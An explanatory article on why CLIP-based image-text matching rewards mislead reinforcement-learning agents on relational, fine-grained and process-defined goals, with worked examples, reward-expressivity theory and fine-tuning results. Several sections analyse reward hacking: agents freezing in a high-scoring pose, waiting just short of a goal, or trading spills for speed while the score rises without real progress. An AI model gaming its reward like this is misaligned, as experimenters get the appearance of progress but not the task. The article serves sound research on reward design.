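# Why image-text matching rewards struggle with relational, fine-grained and process-defined goals

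## What is an image-text matching reward?

An image-text matching reward is a training signal for a robot or a game-playing program that learns by trial and error. A person describes the goal in words, such as "a humanoid robot kneeling". A pretrained neural network then scores how well an image of the scene matches the description, and the learner receives that score as its reward. The network is usually CLIP, which OpenAI released in January 2021 after training it on captioned pictures from the internet. Newer alternatives exist, but the robotics papers *MARVL* (2026) and *VLM-AR3L* (2026) still describe the CLIP score as a common choice.

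Image-text matching rewards are attractive because rewards are hard to write by hand. *RoboCLIP* (Sontakke, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a robot that has to lift an object. A useful reward would grow with the object's height, but a robot with only a camera cannot measure that height directly. A sentence describing the task is much easier to write, and sometimes it is enough. In *Vision-Language Models Are Zero-Shot Reward Models for Reinforcement Learning* (Rocamonde, Montesinos and colleagues, 2023), a simulated humanoid learned to kneel and to do the splits from one sentence per task.

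### Reinforcement learning in brief

In reinforcement learning, the learner (the *agent*) acts in an environment one step at a time. At each step the environment is in some *state*, the agent picks an action, the state changes, and the agent receives a number, the *reward*. The agent's *policy* is its rule for picking actions in each state. Learning means changing the policy so that it collects more reward in the long run, and Klissarov, Bagaria and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering Temporal Structure*, define "the long run" through the *return* from step $t$ onwards:

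$$G_t = R_{t+1} + \gamma R_{t+2} + \gamma^2 R_{t+3} + \dots$$

The *discount factor* $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1 and makes later rewards count for less. At $\gamma = 0.95$, the value Rocamonde and colleagues used for their humanoid, a reward twenty steps later counts about 36% as much as an immediate one.

The agent maximises the return whether or not the return measures success at the task, and this can mislead an experimenter. In CartPole, a standard exercise in which a cart balances a pole, an episode (one attempt) normally ends when the pole falls. Under that rule, any positive reward would teach the agent to balance, because the agent collects rewards for as long as the pole stays up. Rocamonde and colleagues therefore removed the rule before testing CLIP.

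Rewards also differ in how often they give feedback. The survey *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2024) describes a typical *sparse* reward as +1 on success, −1 on failure and 0 at every other step. A *dense* reward gives feedback throughout, for example by measuring the gap between a walking robot's speed and the speed its operator requested. *Zero-Incentive Dynamics* (2025) classes a reward as sparse when the share of possible transitions that give more than the base reward is above zero but far below one. Under a sparse reward, an agent can act for a very long time before it succeeds once and has anything to learn from.

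An image-text matching reward is dense, since every picture gets a score. Klissarov and colleagues credit this density with much better exploration in the game Minecraft. But frequent scores can look informative without rising as the agent gets closer to the goal, and most of the problems with these rewards start with that mismatch.

### How CLIP learns to match pictures with captions

CLIP is a *contrastive encoder*, a pair of networks with one for images and one for text. Each network turns its input into a list of numbers (a vector), and the vectors from both networks have the same length. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained the pair on 400 million images with their captions.

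1. Draw a batch of $N$ image-caption pairs. Radford and colleagues used $N = 32{,}768$.
2. Run every image through the image encoder and every caption through the text encoder, and scale all the vectors to length one.
3. Compute the *cosine similarity* of every image with every caption. This is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors: 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they stand at right angles, −1 if they point in opposite directions. The result is a table of $N \times N$ scores.
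4. Adjust both encoders so that the $N$ scores of true pairs go up and the other $N^2 - N$ scores, about a billion of them, go down.

The quantity that training pushes down in step 4 is the *loss*. Write $c_{ij}$ for the similarity of image $i$ and caption $j$. The loss for image $i$ is

$$L_i = -\log \frac{\exp(c_{ii}/\tau)}{\sum_{j=1}^{N} \exp(c_{ij}/\tau)}$$

The fraction is the probability that the model assigns to the true caption among all $N$ captions in the batch. The *temperature* $\tau$ controls how much a small difference in similarity changes that probability. A second term does the same for each caption across the $N$ images, and training minimises the average of the two terms.

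In this loss, the wrong answers for an image are the captions of the other images in the same batch, as *An Introduction to Vision-Language Modeling* (2024) explains. The encoder therefore only has to tell the right caption from those others, and doesn't have to represent everything the caption says. Radford and colleagues first trained a model to predict the words of each caption, but it learned slowly, so they switched to the easier task of matching whole texts to images.

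If a photograph has the caption "a blue cup on a red saucer", the other 32,767 captions in the batch will mostly be about unrelated things such as dogs, weddings and football grounds. An encoder that registers "cup" and "saucer" but ignores the colours will still rank the true caption above nearly all of them. The colours start to matter only if the batch also contains something like "a red cup on a blue saucer". Researchers call such a near miss a *hard negative*, and a random batch will seldom include one. Without one, the encoder has little pressure to learn more, because the loss can already be very small. At the lowest temperature Radford and colleagues allowed (0.01), the loss for an image is below 0.0001 when its true caption leads every other caption by 0.2 in cosine similarity.

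One half of CLIP's loss resembles a reward because it holds a sentence fixed and compares images. In training, those images were unrelated pictures from the web, while an agent's camera produces thousands of pictures of the same robot in the same room, a fraction of a second apart. The loss didn't directly train CLIP to rank such similar pictures, so it's somewhat surprising that its rankings are ever good enough for an agent to learn from.

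### From similarity to reward

The basic reward is the cosine similarity between the goal sentence and the current image. If $\mathbf{g}$ is the vector of the sentence and $\mathbf{x}(s)$ the vector of the image that the camera takes in state $s$, then

$$R(s) = \frac{\mathbf{g} \cdot \mathbf{x}(s)}{\|\mathbf{g}\| \, \|\mathbf{x}(s)\|}$$

This is a *single-frame reward*, which depends only on the current image. In Rocamonde and colleagues' set-up, the agent acts for a while and stores its experience, CLIP scores the stored images in batches, and a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm updates the policy on the scored steps. The text encoder processes the goal sentence only once. The humanoid trained for 10 million steps, so CLIP scored about 10 million images per agent. Other researchers add a weighted CLIP score to the environment's own reward. *MARVL* describes both practices.

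For example, suppose the vectors had three coordinates: "there is a robot", "its knees are on the floor", and background clutter. (Real CLIP vectors have hundreds of unlabeled coordinates.) Suppose also that the sentence "a robot kneeling" has the vector (4, 3, 0), with length 5, and an image of a robot standing in an empty hall has the vector (3, 0, 0), with length 3. Multiplying the vectors coordinate by coordinate and adding the results gives 12, and dividing that by the product of the lengths, 3 × 5, gives 0.80. The last column of the table is for a variant of the reward described next.

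| Image | Vector | Cosine with the goal | With baseline sentence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Standing, empty hall | (3, 0, 0) | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Kneeling, nearly empty hall | (2, 2, 1) | 0.93 | 0.99 |
| Kneeling, cluttered workshop | (1, 2, 2) | 0.67 | 0.98 |

The standing robot scores 0.80 without doing any of the task, because the sentence mentions a robot and the image shows one. This is harmless by itself if all episodes have the same length, because adding a constant to every reward then doesn't change the ranking of policies, and only differences in score between images matter. The problem is in the bottom row, where kneeling in the workshop scores lower than standing in the hall. An agent that had learned to kneel in the workshop could raise its score by walking to the hall and standing there.

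Rocamonde and colleagues designed a variant to reduce this sort of interference. It adds a neutral baseline sentence that describes the scene without the goal, such as "a humanoid robot". The method draws a line through the vectors of the baseline and goal sentences, moves the image vector towards the nearest point on that line, and measures how close the result is to the goal vector. A setting $\alpha$ controls how far the image vector moves, from 0 (no movement, which gives the plain cosine) to 1 (all the way to the line). With a baseline vector of (1, 0, 0) and $\alpha = 1$, the clutter no longer affects the score, and both kneeling images score above the standing one.

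In practice, the line may miss part of what matters, and Rocamonde and colleagues found that intermediate values of $\alpha$ mostly worked better than either extreme. In MountainCar, where a car has to climb a hill, the baseline sentence made the reward smoother once the experimenters had also drawn the scene more realistically. It did not fix the humanoid tasks that had failed without it. One plausible reason is that projection can only remove information from the image vector, so no choice of line can recover a pose that the encoder never captured.

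*Vision-Language Models as a Source of Rewards* (2023) compares how well an image matches the goal with how well it matches a list of alternative goals. The reward is 1 if the goal's share of the total score passes a threshold, and 0 otherwise. This resembles how CLIP is trained, but the reward depends on which alternatives are on the list.

The other main variant scores a video of the whole episode. In Sontakke and colleagues' version, the reward is zero at every step except the last, when it is the product of the video's vector and the sentence's vector. The video model can in principle use motion, which a single image lacks. But the reward becomes sparse. The agent gets one number for an episode of 128 steps and has to work out which of its actions led to it.

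### Four kinds of goal

How much these design choices matter depends on the goal. An *outcome goal*, such as "the fridge door is shut", concerns only the final state, regardless of how it came about. A *relational goal*, such as "the blue cup is on the red saucer", depends on how objects relate to each other or on which property belongs to which object. A *fine-grained goal* is one where success and failure differ by a small visual detail. For example, "the stove knob points to off" can fail by a few degrees, which may be a handful of pixels in the image. A *process-defined goal* depends on how the agent moved or in what order it acted. "Wash the lettuce before chopping it" is an example, because the bowl can look the same at the end even if the agent chopped first.

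The categories overlap. The cup and the knob are also outcome goals, because they can be judged from the final state. Rocamonde and colleagues limited their experiments to outcome goals, which they considered the most straightforward to specify with an image encoder. Even for these goals, results vary with how the scene looks. *Reward-Zero* (2026) tracked CLIP-based scores against task completion. It found strong, steadily rising scores where the goal state looks very different from the start, and noisier scores where the relevant objects are small or partly hidden.

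### Three sources of failure

When an agent trained this way does the wrong thing, the cause can be the input, the encoder, or how the agent responds to the encoder's mistakes. Distinguishing these causes is useful because they have different remedies.

The input may lack the information needed to judge the task. If two states produce the same image, they get the same vector and the same reward, however good the encoder is. The lettuce is one example, and a cup behind a cereal box is another. Sometimes the problem is easy to fix. Rocamonde and colleagues fixed the humanoid's camera in place because the default camera, which moves with the robot, could make some of their tasks impossible to judge. The sentence can also lack information, and they point out that the reward will be wrong if the description leaves out part of what the person wants. A larger encoder would not help in any of these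 cases, but a second camera, a memory of earlier frames or a fuller sentence might.

The encoder may discard information that the image contains. A person can read the stove knob in the photograph, but the image vectors for "on" and "off" are almost identical, or differ in a direction unrelated to the goal sentence. Researchers can check for this without training an agent by labelling images as success or failure and testing whether the score separates the two groups. Rocamonde and colleagues did so with a measure called EPIC distance. For yes-or-no goals it reduces to $\sqrt{(1-\rho)/2}$, where $\rho$ is the correlation between the score and the human label. The distance is 0 when the two are perfectly correlated and about 0.71 when they are uncorrelated. If the labels are reliable and the distance is large, a better encoder is the natural thing to try.

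The agent may also exploit errors in the score. A reward can separate a set of labelled images well and still be badly wrong about images outside that set. EPIC distance depends on which states are sampled, so a strange pose missing from the sample won't affect it. The learning algorithm searches for whatever scores highest, and over 10 million steps it can reach many strange poses. An error that would barely lower the encoder's accuracy on a test set can end up determining most of what the agent does. Rocamonde and colleagues left robustness to this kind of optimisation pressure to future work. The typical symptom is a matching score that keeps rising during training while a person watching the videos sees no progress on the task.

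## Which goals can no single frame show?

Some goals can't be captured by a single-frame reward, even with a perfect encoder and a free choice of score for every possible picture. For a given goal sentence, the same picture gets the same score every time it appears, so the reward can't depend on anything the picture leaves out, such as what happened a minute ago or what is behind a cereal box.

### The return ignores the order of frames

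Let $o_t$ be the frame at step $t$ and $r(o_t)$ its score. Without discounting, the return of an episode with $T$ frames is a plain sum, and grouping identical frames gives

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} r(o_t) = \sum_{o} n(o)\, r(o)$$

where $n(o)$ is the number of times picture $o$ appears. The right-hand side contains no $t$. Two episodes with the same frames in a different order therefore earn the same return, whatever the sentence and however good the encoder. If closing a drawer produces the same pictures as opening it, in reverse, then both earn the same.

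With a discount factor below 1 timing does matter, but not in a way that follows the task. Take an episode with picture $a$ at step $i$ and picture $b$ at a later step $j$, and swap the two. The return changes by

$$(\gamma^{i-1} - \gamma^{j-1})\,(r(b) - r(a))$$

The first bracket is positive, so the swap increases the discounted return whenever the later frame had the higher score. Discounting favours reaching high-scoring frames early, regardless of the order the task requires.

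For example, suppose a frame of the robot washing lettuce scores 0.25, a frame of it chopping scores 0.30, and $\gamma = 0.95$. Washing first earns 0.25 + 0.95 × 0.30 = 0.535, and chopping first earns 0.5375, so the reward favors the wrong order. Swapping the two scores would make washing first earn more than chopping first, but washing twice would then earn 0.585, more than either order, so the agent would never chop.

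The same holds when chance plays a part. Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *MVR*, use a standard quantity called the state-occupancy distribution, the discounted share of time that a policy spends in each state. If $p_t(s)$ is the chance that the agent is in state $s$ at step $t$, this share is

$$D(s) = (1-\gamma)\left[\,p_1(s) + \gamma\, p_2(s) + \gamma^2 p_3(s) + \dots\right]$$

For any reward that depends only on the state, the expected return is the sum of $r(s)\,D(s)$ over all states, divided by $1-\gamma$, where $D(s)$ is the policy's discounted state distribution. Two policies with the same distribution therefore have the same expected return, even if one achieves the goal and the other doesn't.

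### Why freezing can beat running

Running is a cycle of poses. Suppose a stride has four, which score 0.30, 0.26, 0.24 and 0.26 (invented numbers) against the sentence "a humanoid robot running". A robot that holds the highest-scoring pose gets 0.30 per step, more than the 0.265 average for a robot that runs properly.

| Behaviour | Average score | Return over 100 steps |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Running through all four poses | 0.265 | 26.5 |
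| Rocking between the first two poses | 0.28 | 28.0 |
| Holding the first pose | 0.30 | 30.0 |

Holding the best pose still yields more reward than running when future rewards are discounted. At $\gamma = 0.95$, a robot that starts in that pose and continues forever collects a discounted total of 6.00 by holding it and about 5.32 by running.

A better encoder wouldn't help either. An average is never higher than the largest number in it, so whatever the scores are, holding the best-scoring pose of the stride earns at least as much reward as running. The most a perfect encoder could do is score all four poses equally, and then the agent would have no reason to prefer running to holding one pose. Rewarding the change in score between frames also fails. Holding a pose then earns nothing, but a full stride also earns nothing in total, because its rises and falls cancel out (−0.04, −0.02, +0.02,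 +0.04).

This assumes that the robot can hold the pose, which may be physically impossible. A runner in mid-stride, for example, can have both feet off the ground. If every other behavior the robot can sustain, including rocking and other partial movements, scores below 0.265 on average, running earns the highest reward. That depends on the robot's body, and the experimenter may not know in advance.

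Luo and colleagues describe the same pitfall, and it probably occurred in their own experiments. Their simulated humanoid had to run at 5 metres per second, with a maximum return of 1,000. Trained on the task reward alone, it averaged about 648. When they added an image-text score for "a humanoid robot running", the average fell to 15. This is consistent with the robot freezing, but other behaviour could also produce a low return. Each average comes from only three training runs, and Luo and colleagues built the image-based baseline themselves by fitting a model to the CLIP scores of a sample of episodes.

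The results only roughly fit the freezing explanation, under which the image score should hurt moving tasks and help still ones. The score helped with standing (577 to 729) and with balancing on a tilting board (257 to 654), and it hurt on stairs and slopes. But it made almost no difference to walking on flat ground, and it made sitting down on a nearby chair much worse (822 to 294). Freezing can't explain that last result, since a robot frozen in a sitting pose would satisfy the task.

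### Different histories that end in the same picture

Some goals, such as "bring the glass without spilling", restrict what may happen along the way. A robot that spills, mops up and then arrives produces the same final image as a robot that never spilled, so both get the same score from then on.

The experimenter could try to penalize the spill by giving a low score to frames where the puddle is visible. But a robot can make up for that penalty by delivering the glass sooner. Suppose frames score 0.20 on the way, 0.30 once the glass is delivered, and 0 when a puddle is visible. Over 100 steps, a careful robot that arrives after 40 steps earns 40 × 0.20 + 60 × 0.30 = 26. A careless robot that arrives after 20 steps, with a puddle in view for 5 of them, earns 15 × 0.20 + 80 × 0.30 = 27. A harsher penalty would reverse this ranking, but a faster careless route could require a still harsher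 one, and the cosine can't go below −1.

Other goals can fail without any single frame showing the failure. *ViSTa Dataset* (Wybitul, Gunter and colleagues, 2024) contains more than 4,000 videos with step-by-step descriptions, for testing how well models judge tasks made of several actions. In the video "heat up an apple", the agent puts an apple in a microwave, turns it on, waits, and picks the apple up again. At the end the agent is holding an apple, as it could have been at the start. A reward based only on the last frame would also reward an agent that never went near the microwave. In other videos, a person shuffles similar-looking objects, and anyone who saw only the last frame would have to guess which object was which.

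A thermometer could measure the apple's current temperature, but once the floor is clean and dry, the room may hold no trace of the spill. Knowing that there had been a spill would then require a memory of the room's earlier state.

### What the camera can't show

Occlusion can also stop a single frame from showing whether a goal has been met, even when the goal doesn't depend on past events. If a cereal box hides the cup, a second camera would reveal it, but memory would help only if an earlier frame showed the robot putting the cup down.

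Robots often block the view with their own bodies, and video also misses anything that stays out of sight. Luo and colleagues varied the camera angle in a task where a humanoid, rewarded from video, has to sit down on a movable chair. The two side cameras gave average returns of 659 and 724, against 528 and 452 for the other two. Luo and colleagues point out that the distance between robot and chair is easier to judge from the side. For running, the best angle was one of the two that had done worst for sitting. Most of these averages varied by more than 100 points between training runs, so the exact ranking is uncertain, but there is no reason to expect one angle to suit every task.

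Adding a camera doesn't always help, though. When Luo and colleagues added one on the wrist of a robot arm, success rose from 60% to 80% at pushing an object past a wall but fell from 50% to 20% at pushing a block backwards. Average success over ten tasks fell slightly, from 54% to 51%. With five runs per task, the changes on individual tasks could easily be due to chance.

### Tasks that no Markov reward can express

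A *Markov reward* depends only on the current state or transition, not on earlier history. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) studied which goals such rewards can't express, even when they can use everything about the current state, including facts that no camera shows. If the state determines the picture, a single-frame reward is a special case of a Markov reward, so it can't express those goals either.

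Abel and colleagues studied three kinds of task: a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies, and a ranking of trajectories (sequences of states and actions). A reward expresses a task if the returns it produces from the start state respect the set or the ranking. They proved that for each kind, some environments have tasks that no Markov reward expresses.

Their clearest example has two states and two actions, and the agent must take each action in exactly one of the states. To make it concrete, picture an agent that moves back and forth between a kitchen and a hall, with a red and a blue button in each room. It should press red in one room and blue in the other, and either arrangement will do. Suppose also that the buttons don't affect where it goes next. The return is then a kitchen part plus a hall part. Write $V(\text{red}, \text{blue})$ for the return from pressing red in the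 kitchen and blue in the hall. Adding up the parts gives

$$V(\text{red}, \text{blue}) + V(\text{blue}, \text{red}) = V(\text{red}, \text{red}) + V(\text{blue}, \text{blue})$$

The rewards of the two good policies add up to the same total as those of the two bad ones, so the good policies can't both score higher than both bad ones. No choice of rewards changes this, because each button is fine by itself and only the combination matters. Abel and colleagues give a similar example on a grid, where the state is the agent's position and the task is to always move in the same direction. Any direction is acceptable in any one square, but the position doesn't record which direction the agent moved before.

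Abel and colleagues tested how common such tasks are by drawing random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, usually with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, some of the sets were impossible to express with rewards, and this was more common when the acceptable policies differed more from each other. They also found an efficient algorithm for checking whether a given task can be expressed. It computes how much discounted time each acceptable policy spends in each state, does the same for every policy that differs from an acceptable one by a single action, and looks for rewards that make the acceptable policies equally good and better than these neighbours. If no such rewards exist, the task is inexpressible.

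The theorem is narrower than it may sound. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) points out that one of the counterexamples requires a preference between two policies that differ only in a state neither ever reaches. That objection seems fair, but it doesn't apply to the button task, where the agent visits both rooms. The paper also stresses that the limits apply to rewards that are Markov in the environment's own state space. If the state included the last button pressed, the button task would be easy. Another solution is to use several reward numbers at once. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) proves that such rewards can characterise any set of deterministic policies, but a cosine similarity is only one number.

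A sharp photograph doesn't show speed, so single-frame rewards have trouble with goals such as running at a set speed. The task is still possible, because the humanoid's speed is part of its state and the task reward in Luo and colleagues' experiment is based directly on it.

### Does order leave visible traces?

One could object that most of this is artificial, because real actions leave visible changes. A cake iced before baking looks different from one iced afterwards. Many sequences also have only one possible order, such as opening a drawer and then taking a banana out of it. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2024) make a similar argument in *The Dark Side of Rich Rewards*. Their theoretical analysis of rewards from vision-language models assumes that certain intermediate states capture whether an agent has followed an instruction, because instructions often have an end goal that a definite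 state can indicate.

The objection is right about many tasks. Wybitul and colleagues found that CLIP could often match videos of several actions to their descriptions even when the frames were averaged together, which removes information about their order. CLIP did far worse when the candidate descriptions listed the same actions in different orders.

But that second result doesn't show that the order was invisible. In one of the examples, someone puts a fork in a sink, turns the water on and picks the fork up. In the other version, they pick the fork up, put it back and turn the water on. The first video ends with the fork in a hand and the second with the fork in the sink. A perfect encoder could tell them apart from the last frame, so if CLIP confuses them, the problem is the encoder, not the input.

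The final frame can't show which step came first when either order gives the same result. Huang and colleagues give the example "turn off the machinery, then perform maintenance". A worker who services a running machine and then switches it off leaves it serviced and silent, just as if the steps had been done in the right order. A frame from the middle might reveal the mistake if it shows that the machine is running, but as with the puddle, the agent may still make the mistake if the reward it gains outweighs the penalty. If a guard has to visit four rooms in a fixed order, no single frame reveals a mistake, because each room looks the same whenever the guard arrives.

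It's worth checking each task separately by comparing the frames from the right way of doing it with those from the most tempting wrong way. If every frame from the wrong way also occurs in the right way, and equally often, no encoder can tell the two apart without help from discounting.

### Giving the reward a memory

A few recent frames are enough to show motion. Motion blur can put some of the same information in a single frame, because a slow shutter records a moving leg as a streak whose length depends on the leg's speed. But the streak looks much the same whether the leg is moving forwards or backwards, and simulators typically render frames without blur.

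Stacked frames are more reliable. A reward computed from the last two frames together can depend on how far the leg moved and in which direction. It can also be low when the two frames are identical, so that holding a pose no longer earns a high return. The order argument still applies, but to short clips instead of single frames, so two episodes with the same clips in a different order earn the same undiscounted return. At 30 frames per second, a stack of four covers about a tenth of a second, which is long enough to capture a leg's movement but too short to show that the robot washed the lettuce a minute ago.

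At the other extreme, the state could include the entire history. Every task that depends on history then becomes Markov, but the agent never meets the same state twice. With only ten possible pictures, there are $10^{20}$ histories of twenty steps. Abel and colleagues give this growth as one reason for studying Markov rewards.

*Reward machines* keep only the part of the history that matters. Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues (2018) introduced them in *Using Reward Machines for High-Level Task Specification and Decomposition in Reinforcement Learning*. A reward machine is a small diagram of stages with arrows between them. At each step, a *labelling function* identifies which events are happening. Those events determine which arrow the machine follows, and the arrow determines the reward.

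One of their examples is an office where an agent has to visit locations A, B, C and D in that order. The machine has four stages:

1. Wait for A, and ignore everything else.
2. Wait for B.
3. Wait for C.
4. Wait for D, pay a reward of 1, and return to the first stage.

The agent gets a reward of 1 for reaching D in the fourth stage and 0 in the other stages, although the picture is the same. The reward is therefore Markov only in the agent's position and the stage together, and standard learning algorithms work as long as the agent also knows the stage. Tracking the four stages only quadruples the number of states.

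Prohibitions work the same way. In another task from the same office, the agent has to deliver coffee without stepping on any decorations. Stepping on one moves the machine to a stage with no way out and no further reward, so the agent can't make up for it by being quick. A machine for "never spill" would likewise stop rewarding a robot after a spill, however well it mopped up.

Reward machines can't represent every kind of history. They have a finite number of stages, so a machine can count to three with a stage for each count, but it can't count indefinitely. A later paper, *Reward Machines* (Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues, 2020), also describes a side effect of breaking a task into stages. If the agent learns each stage as a separate skill, with a bonus for finishing it quickly, it goes to the nearest coffee machine even when one further away would make the whole trip shorter. Learning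 a single policy over both positions and stages avoids this.

For a robot with a camera, the labelling function is the hard part. In the office, a program can look up the agent's position on a map, but in a kitchen the labelling function has to recognise from pixels that the microwave is on with the apple inside. If it does this by thresholding CLIP's score, one false detection can advance the reward machine to the wrong stage, and every later reward in the episode may also be wrong.

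## Why does unfinished work score almost as high as finished work?

For many tasks, CLIP's score rises only slightly when a step is completed, and for some it falls as the work progresses, so a threshold on the score can't reliably detect a finished step. The image usually shows whether a step is finished, since anyone can see whether a drawer is half open or fully open, so the problem lies in which features contrastive training teaches the encoder to detect.

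### Captions seldom mention progress

People caption a photograph by naming what is in it. "An old oak drawer full of letters" fits a half-open drawer as well as a fully open one. Recognising a drawer and some letters is nearly always enough to pick this caption out of a training batch, and CLIP's loss doesn't directly train the model to score a later moment of an action above an earlier one. The score may still rise as a drawer opens, because some captions on the internet mention open drawers, but it needn't rise steadily.

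Alakuijala, McLean and colleagues (2024) ran into this problem in *Video-Language Critic* when they were comparing candidate reward models. They had 2,700 videos of a simulated robot grasping objects, with captions such as "Grasp the cylinder". The usual measures of caption matching were a poor guide to whether a model tracked progress, because a model can do part of the matching just by connecting the objects in the caption with those in the scene. They therefore built a separate test, in which the robot reaches for different objects in the same scene and only one attempt is correct.

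### Waiting just short of the goal

Suppose a nearly open drawer scores 0.28 and a fully open one 0.30 (invented numbers). An episode lasts 100 steps, without discounting, and the robot has nearly opened the drawer by the end of step 20. It can then wait or finish opening it in five more steps.

| From step 21 | Calculation | Return |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wait until the end | 80 × 0.28 | 22.4 |
| Finish, and the episode continues | 5 × 0.28 + 75 × 0.30 | 23.9 |
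| Finish, and success ends the episode | 5 × 0.28 + 1 × 0.30 | 1.70 |

If the episode continues after success, finishing yields about 7% more reward than waiting. If success ends the episode, waiting yields thirteen times as much as finishing, because the robot that finishes gives up 74 further steps of reward. Experimenters often end an episode once the task is done, which is harmless under a sparse reward but teaches the agent to wait instead of finishing under an image-text matching reward. Discounting doesn't help much. At $\gamma = 0.95$, waiting forever yields a return of 5.6, compared with 1.50 for finishing after five steps.

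A success bonus would fix this, but only if it exceeded 20.7, about seventy times the score of a finished frame. It would also require a reliable success detector, and an experimenter who has one needs the image score less.

Letting the episode continue is easier, but then the incentive to finish depends entirely on the 0.02 gap. Suppose the gripper partly hides the drawer once it is fully open, and the finished frame scores 0.27 instead of 0.30. Finishing then earns 5 × 0.28 + 75 × 0.27 = 21.65, less than waiting. Any error that lowers the finished frame's score by more than 0.02 has this effect, and it doesn't average out over 75 steps, because the same picture gets the same score every time. Errors that raise the score of an unfinished frame can also make waiting the better choice. There are many ways to hold a drawer nearly open, and if one of them scores 0.31 by mistake, holding the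 drawer that way for 80 steps earns 24.8, more than the 23.9 for finishing.

The experimenter could instead reward the change in score from one step to the next. The robot then gets nothing for waiting and 0.02 for finishing, whether or not the episode ends, so it no longer gains by delaying. But that 0.02 is now its only incentive to finish, and the same small error can make it negative.

### Do scores rise while an expert works?

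The size of the gap for real encoders has to be measured. In *Revisiting the Learning Objectives of Vision-Language Reward Models*, Roy, Barbeau and colleagues (2025) tested a related question, whether scores rise at all. They used SigLIP2, a newer contrastive encoder, on three tasks from Meta-World, a collection of simulated robot-arm tasks with hand-written rewards. The arm had to press a button, open a drawer or open a door.

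The first test used 10,000 pairs of moments per task, drawn from random and clumsy attempts. The encoder got a pair right if it scored the moment with the higher task reward as the better match for the goal sentence. SigLIP2 without further training averaged 46.85%, below the 50% expected from guessing.

The second test used 50 expert demonstrations per task and a measure called *value-order correlation*. It ranks the frames of a demonstration by score, ranks them again by time, and checks how well the two rankings agree. If $d_t$ is the difference between the two ranks of frame $t$, and no two of the $T$ frames tie, the rank correlation is

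$$\text{VOC} = 1 - \frac{6\sum_{t} d_t^2}{T(T^2-1)}$$

Four frames that score 0.24, 0.27, 0.26 and 0.30 have ranks 1, 3, 2 and 4. The squared differences between these ranks and the frames' order add up to 2, so the correlation is 1 − 12/60 = 0.8. The correlation is 1 if the score always rises and −1 if it always falls. Roy and colleagues report it as a percentage.

SigLIP2's average was −18.46, meaning that the match with the goal sentence tended to get worse as the expert got closer to the goal. For the button seen from one camera, the figure was −72.80. A plausible reason is that the arm gradually covers the button, though Roy and colleagues didn't test this. The camera angle matters, since the drawer gave −56.76 from one angle and +19.7 from another.

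A high value-order correlation would not have been enough either, because it considers only the order of the scores. Scores of 0.280, 0.281, 0.282 and 0.283 get a perfect 1, although even a slight error would hide the differences between them. A score that only tracked elapsed time would also get a perfect 1 on every expert demonstration. The measure shows whether the score rises when the task is going well, but not how the score changes when the task is going badly.

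### A more favourable but very small test

*Reward-Zero* reports better results from CLIP. Its benchmark takes frames from six successful simulated episodes at 0%, 33%, 66% and 100% of completion. CLIP's score rose in 13 of the 18 steps between consecutive frames. The last frame scored higher than the first in all six episodes, but the score rose at every stage in only two.

A sample of 18 is too small to settle much. Coin flips would get 13 or more right about 5% of the time, and a score of 13 is compatible with a true accuracy anywhere from roughly 50% to 90%. The second-best method got 12. It used a generative vision-language model to describe each frame and a text encoder to compare the description with the goal. The model often described progress that hadn't happened, for example by calling a peg "partially inserted" while it lay on the table. When a more cautious prompt included the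 phrase "No actions completed" for doubtful cases, the model used it for every frame and got 0 out of 18.

The CLIP score in this benchmark also had help. It is not the plain cosine but

$$\Phi(s) = 0.7\,\cos(\text{image}, \text{goal sentence}) - 0.3\,\cos(\text{image}, \text{first image})$$

The second term penalises a frame for looking like the start of the episode. The first frame gets the full penalty of 0.3, because its similarity to itself is 1. If the last frame has a similarity of 0.95 to the first, the penalty shrinks by 0.015, and the benchmark counts any rise above 0.001 as correct. The match with the goal sentence could therefore fall by almost 0.02 and the comparison would still count as a success. So the perfect six out of six may reflect little more than a change in the picture. The second term also helps the first of the three steps in each episode in this way. It helps much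 less with the step that matters for loitering, which is the last one, from 66% to 100% of the episode.

*Reward-Zero* also reports training runs in which agents learned faster and more steadily when the score was added to a hand-made dense reward than with that reward alone. One agent was a four-legged robot that had to walk to a target. The results suggest that the score can speed up learning when another reward already leads to the goal. The runs didn't test whether an agent would finish the task with the score alone. Walking to a target also changes the image much more than pushing in a peg that covers only a few pixels of CLIP's input.

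### Training the score to rise

If contrastive training does not push the score to rise, fine-tuning can add a loss that does. Roy and colleagues fine-tuned SigLIP2 on 132 expert demonstrations, three for each of the other Meta-World tasks. They varied the loss and kept the encoder, data and tests the same.

The simplest of their losses is a *triplet loss*, which uses a goal sentence $g$, an earlier frame $x_i$ and a later frame $x_j$ from the same demonstration. Write $S$ for similarity. An expert should be closer to the goal at the later frame, so one would like

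$$S(g, x_j) \ge S(g, x_i) + \alpha$$

where $\alpha$ is a margin that the later frame should win by. When the condition fails, it fails by $S(g, x_i) - S(g, x_j) + \alpha$. When it holds, there is nothing to correct. Adding up the shortfalls over all triplets gives the loss:

$$L = \sum \max\left(0,\; S(g, x_i) - S(g, x_j) + \alpha\right)$$

With a margin of 0.05, the drawer frames scoring 0.28 and 0.30 would add 0.03 to the loss, and training would widen the gap between their scores until it reached 0.05.

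Roy and colleagues compared this with five other losses, including two modelled on the earlier methods R3M and LIV. The table shows averages over the three tasks, then the value-order correlation for each task with scores averaged across all three cameras.

| Encoder | Pairs right (%) | Average VOC | Button | Drawer | Door |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SigLIP2, untuned | 46.85 | −18.46 | −56.30 | −28.84 | 11.82 |
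| LIV-style loss | 52.07 | 33.99 | 42.9 | 80.40 | −0.64 |
| R3M-style loss | 66.40 | 61.35 | 86.87 | 87.22 | 14.33 |
| Triplet loss | 68.88 | 62.64 | 95.07 | 90.17 | 6.70 |

With a small amount of fine-tuning, the score went from mostly falling to mostly rising on tasks that were not in the fine-tuning data. The choice between the triplet loss and the R3M-style loss hardly matters, because their average correlations differ by about one point, which is small compared with their variation of about nine points. Both losses directly train the model to match later frames to the sentence better than earlier ones.

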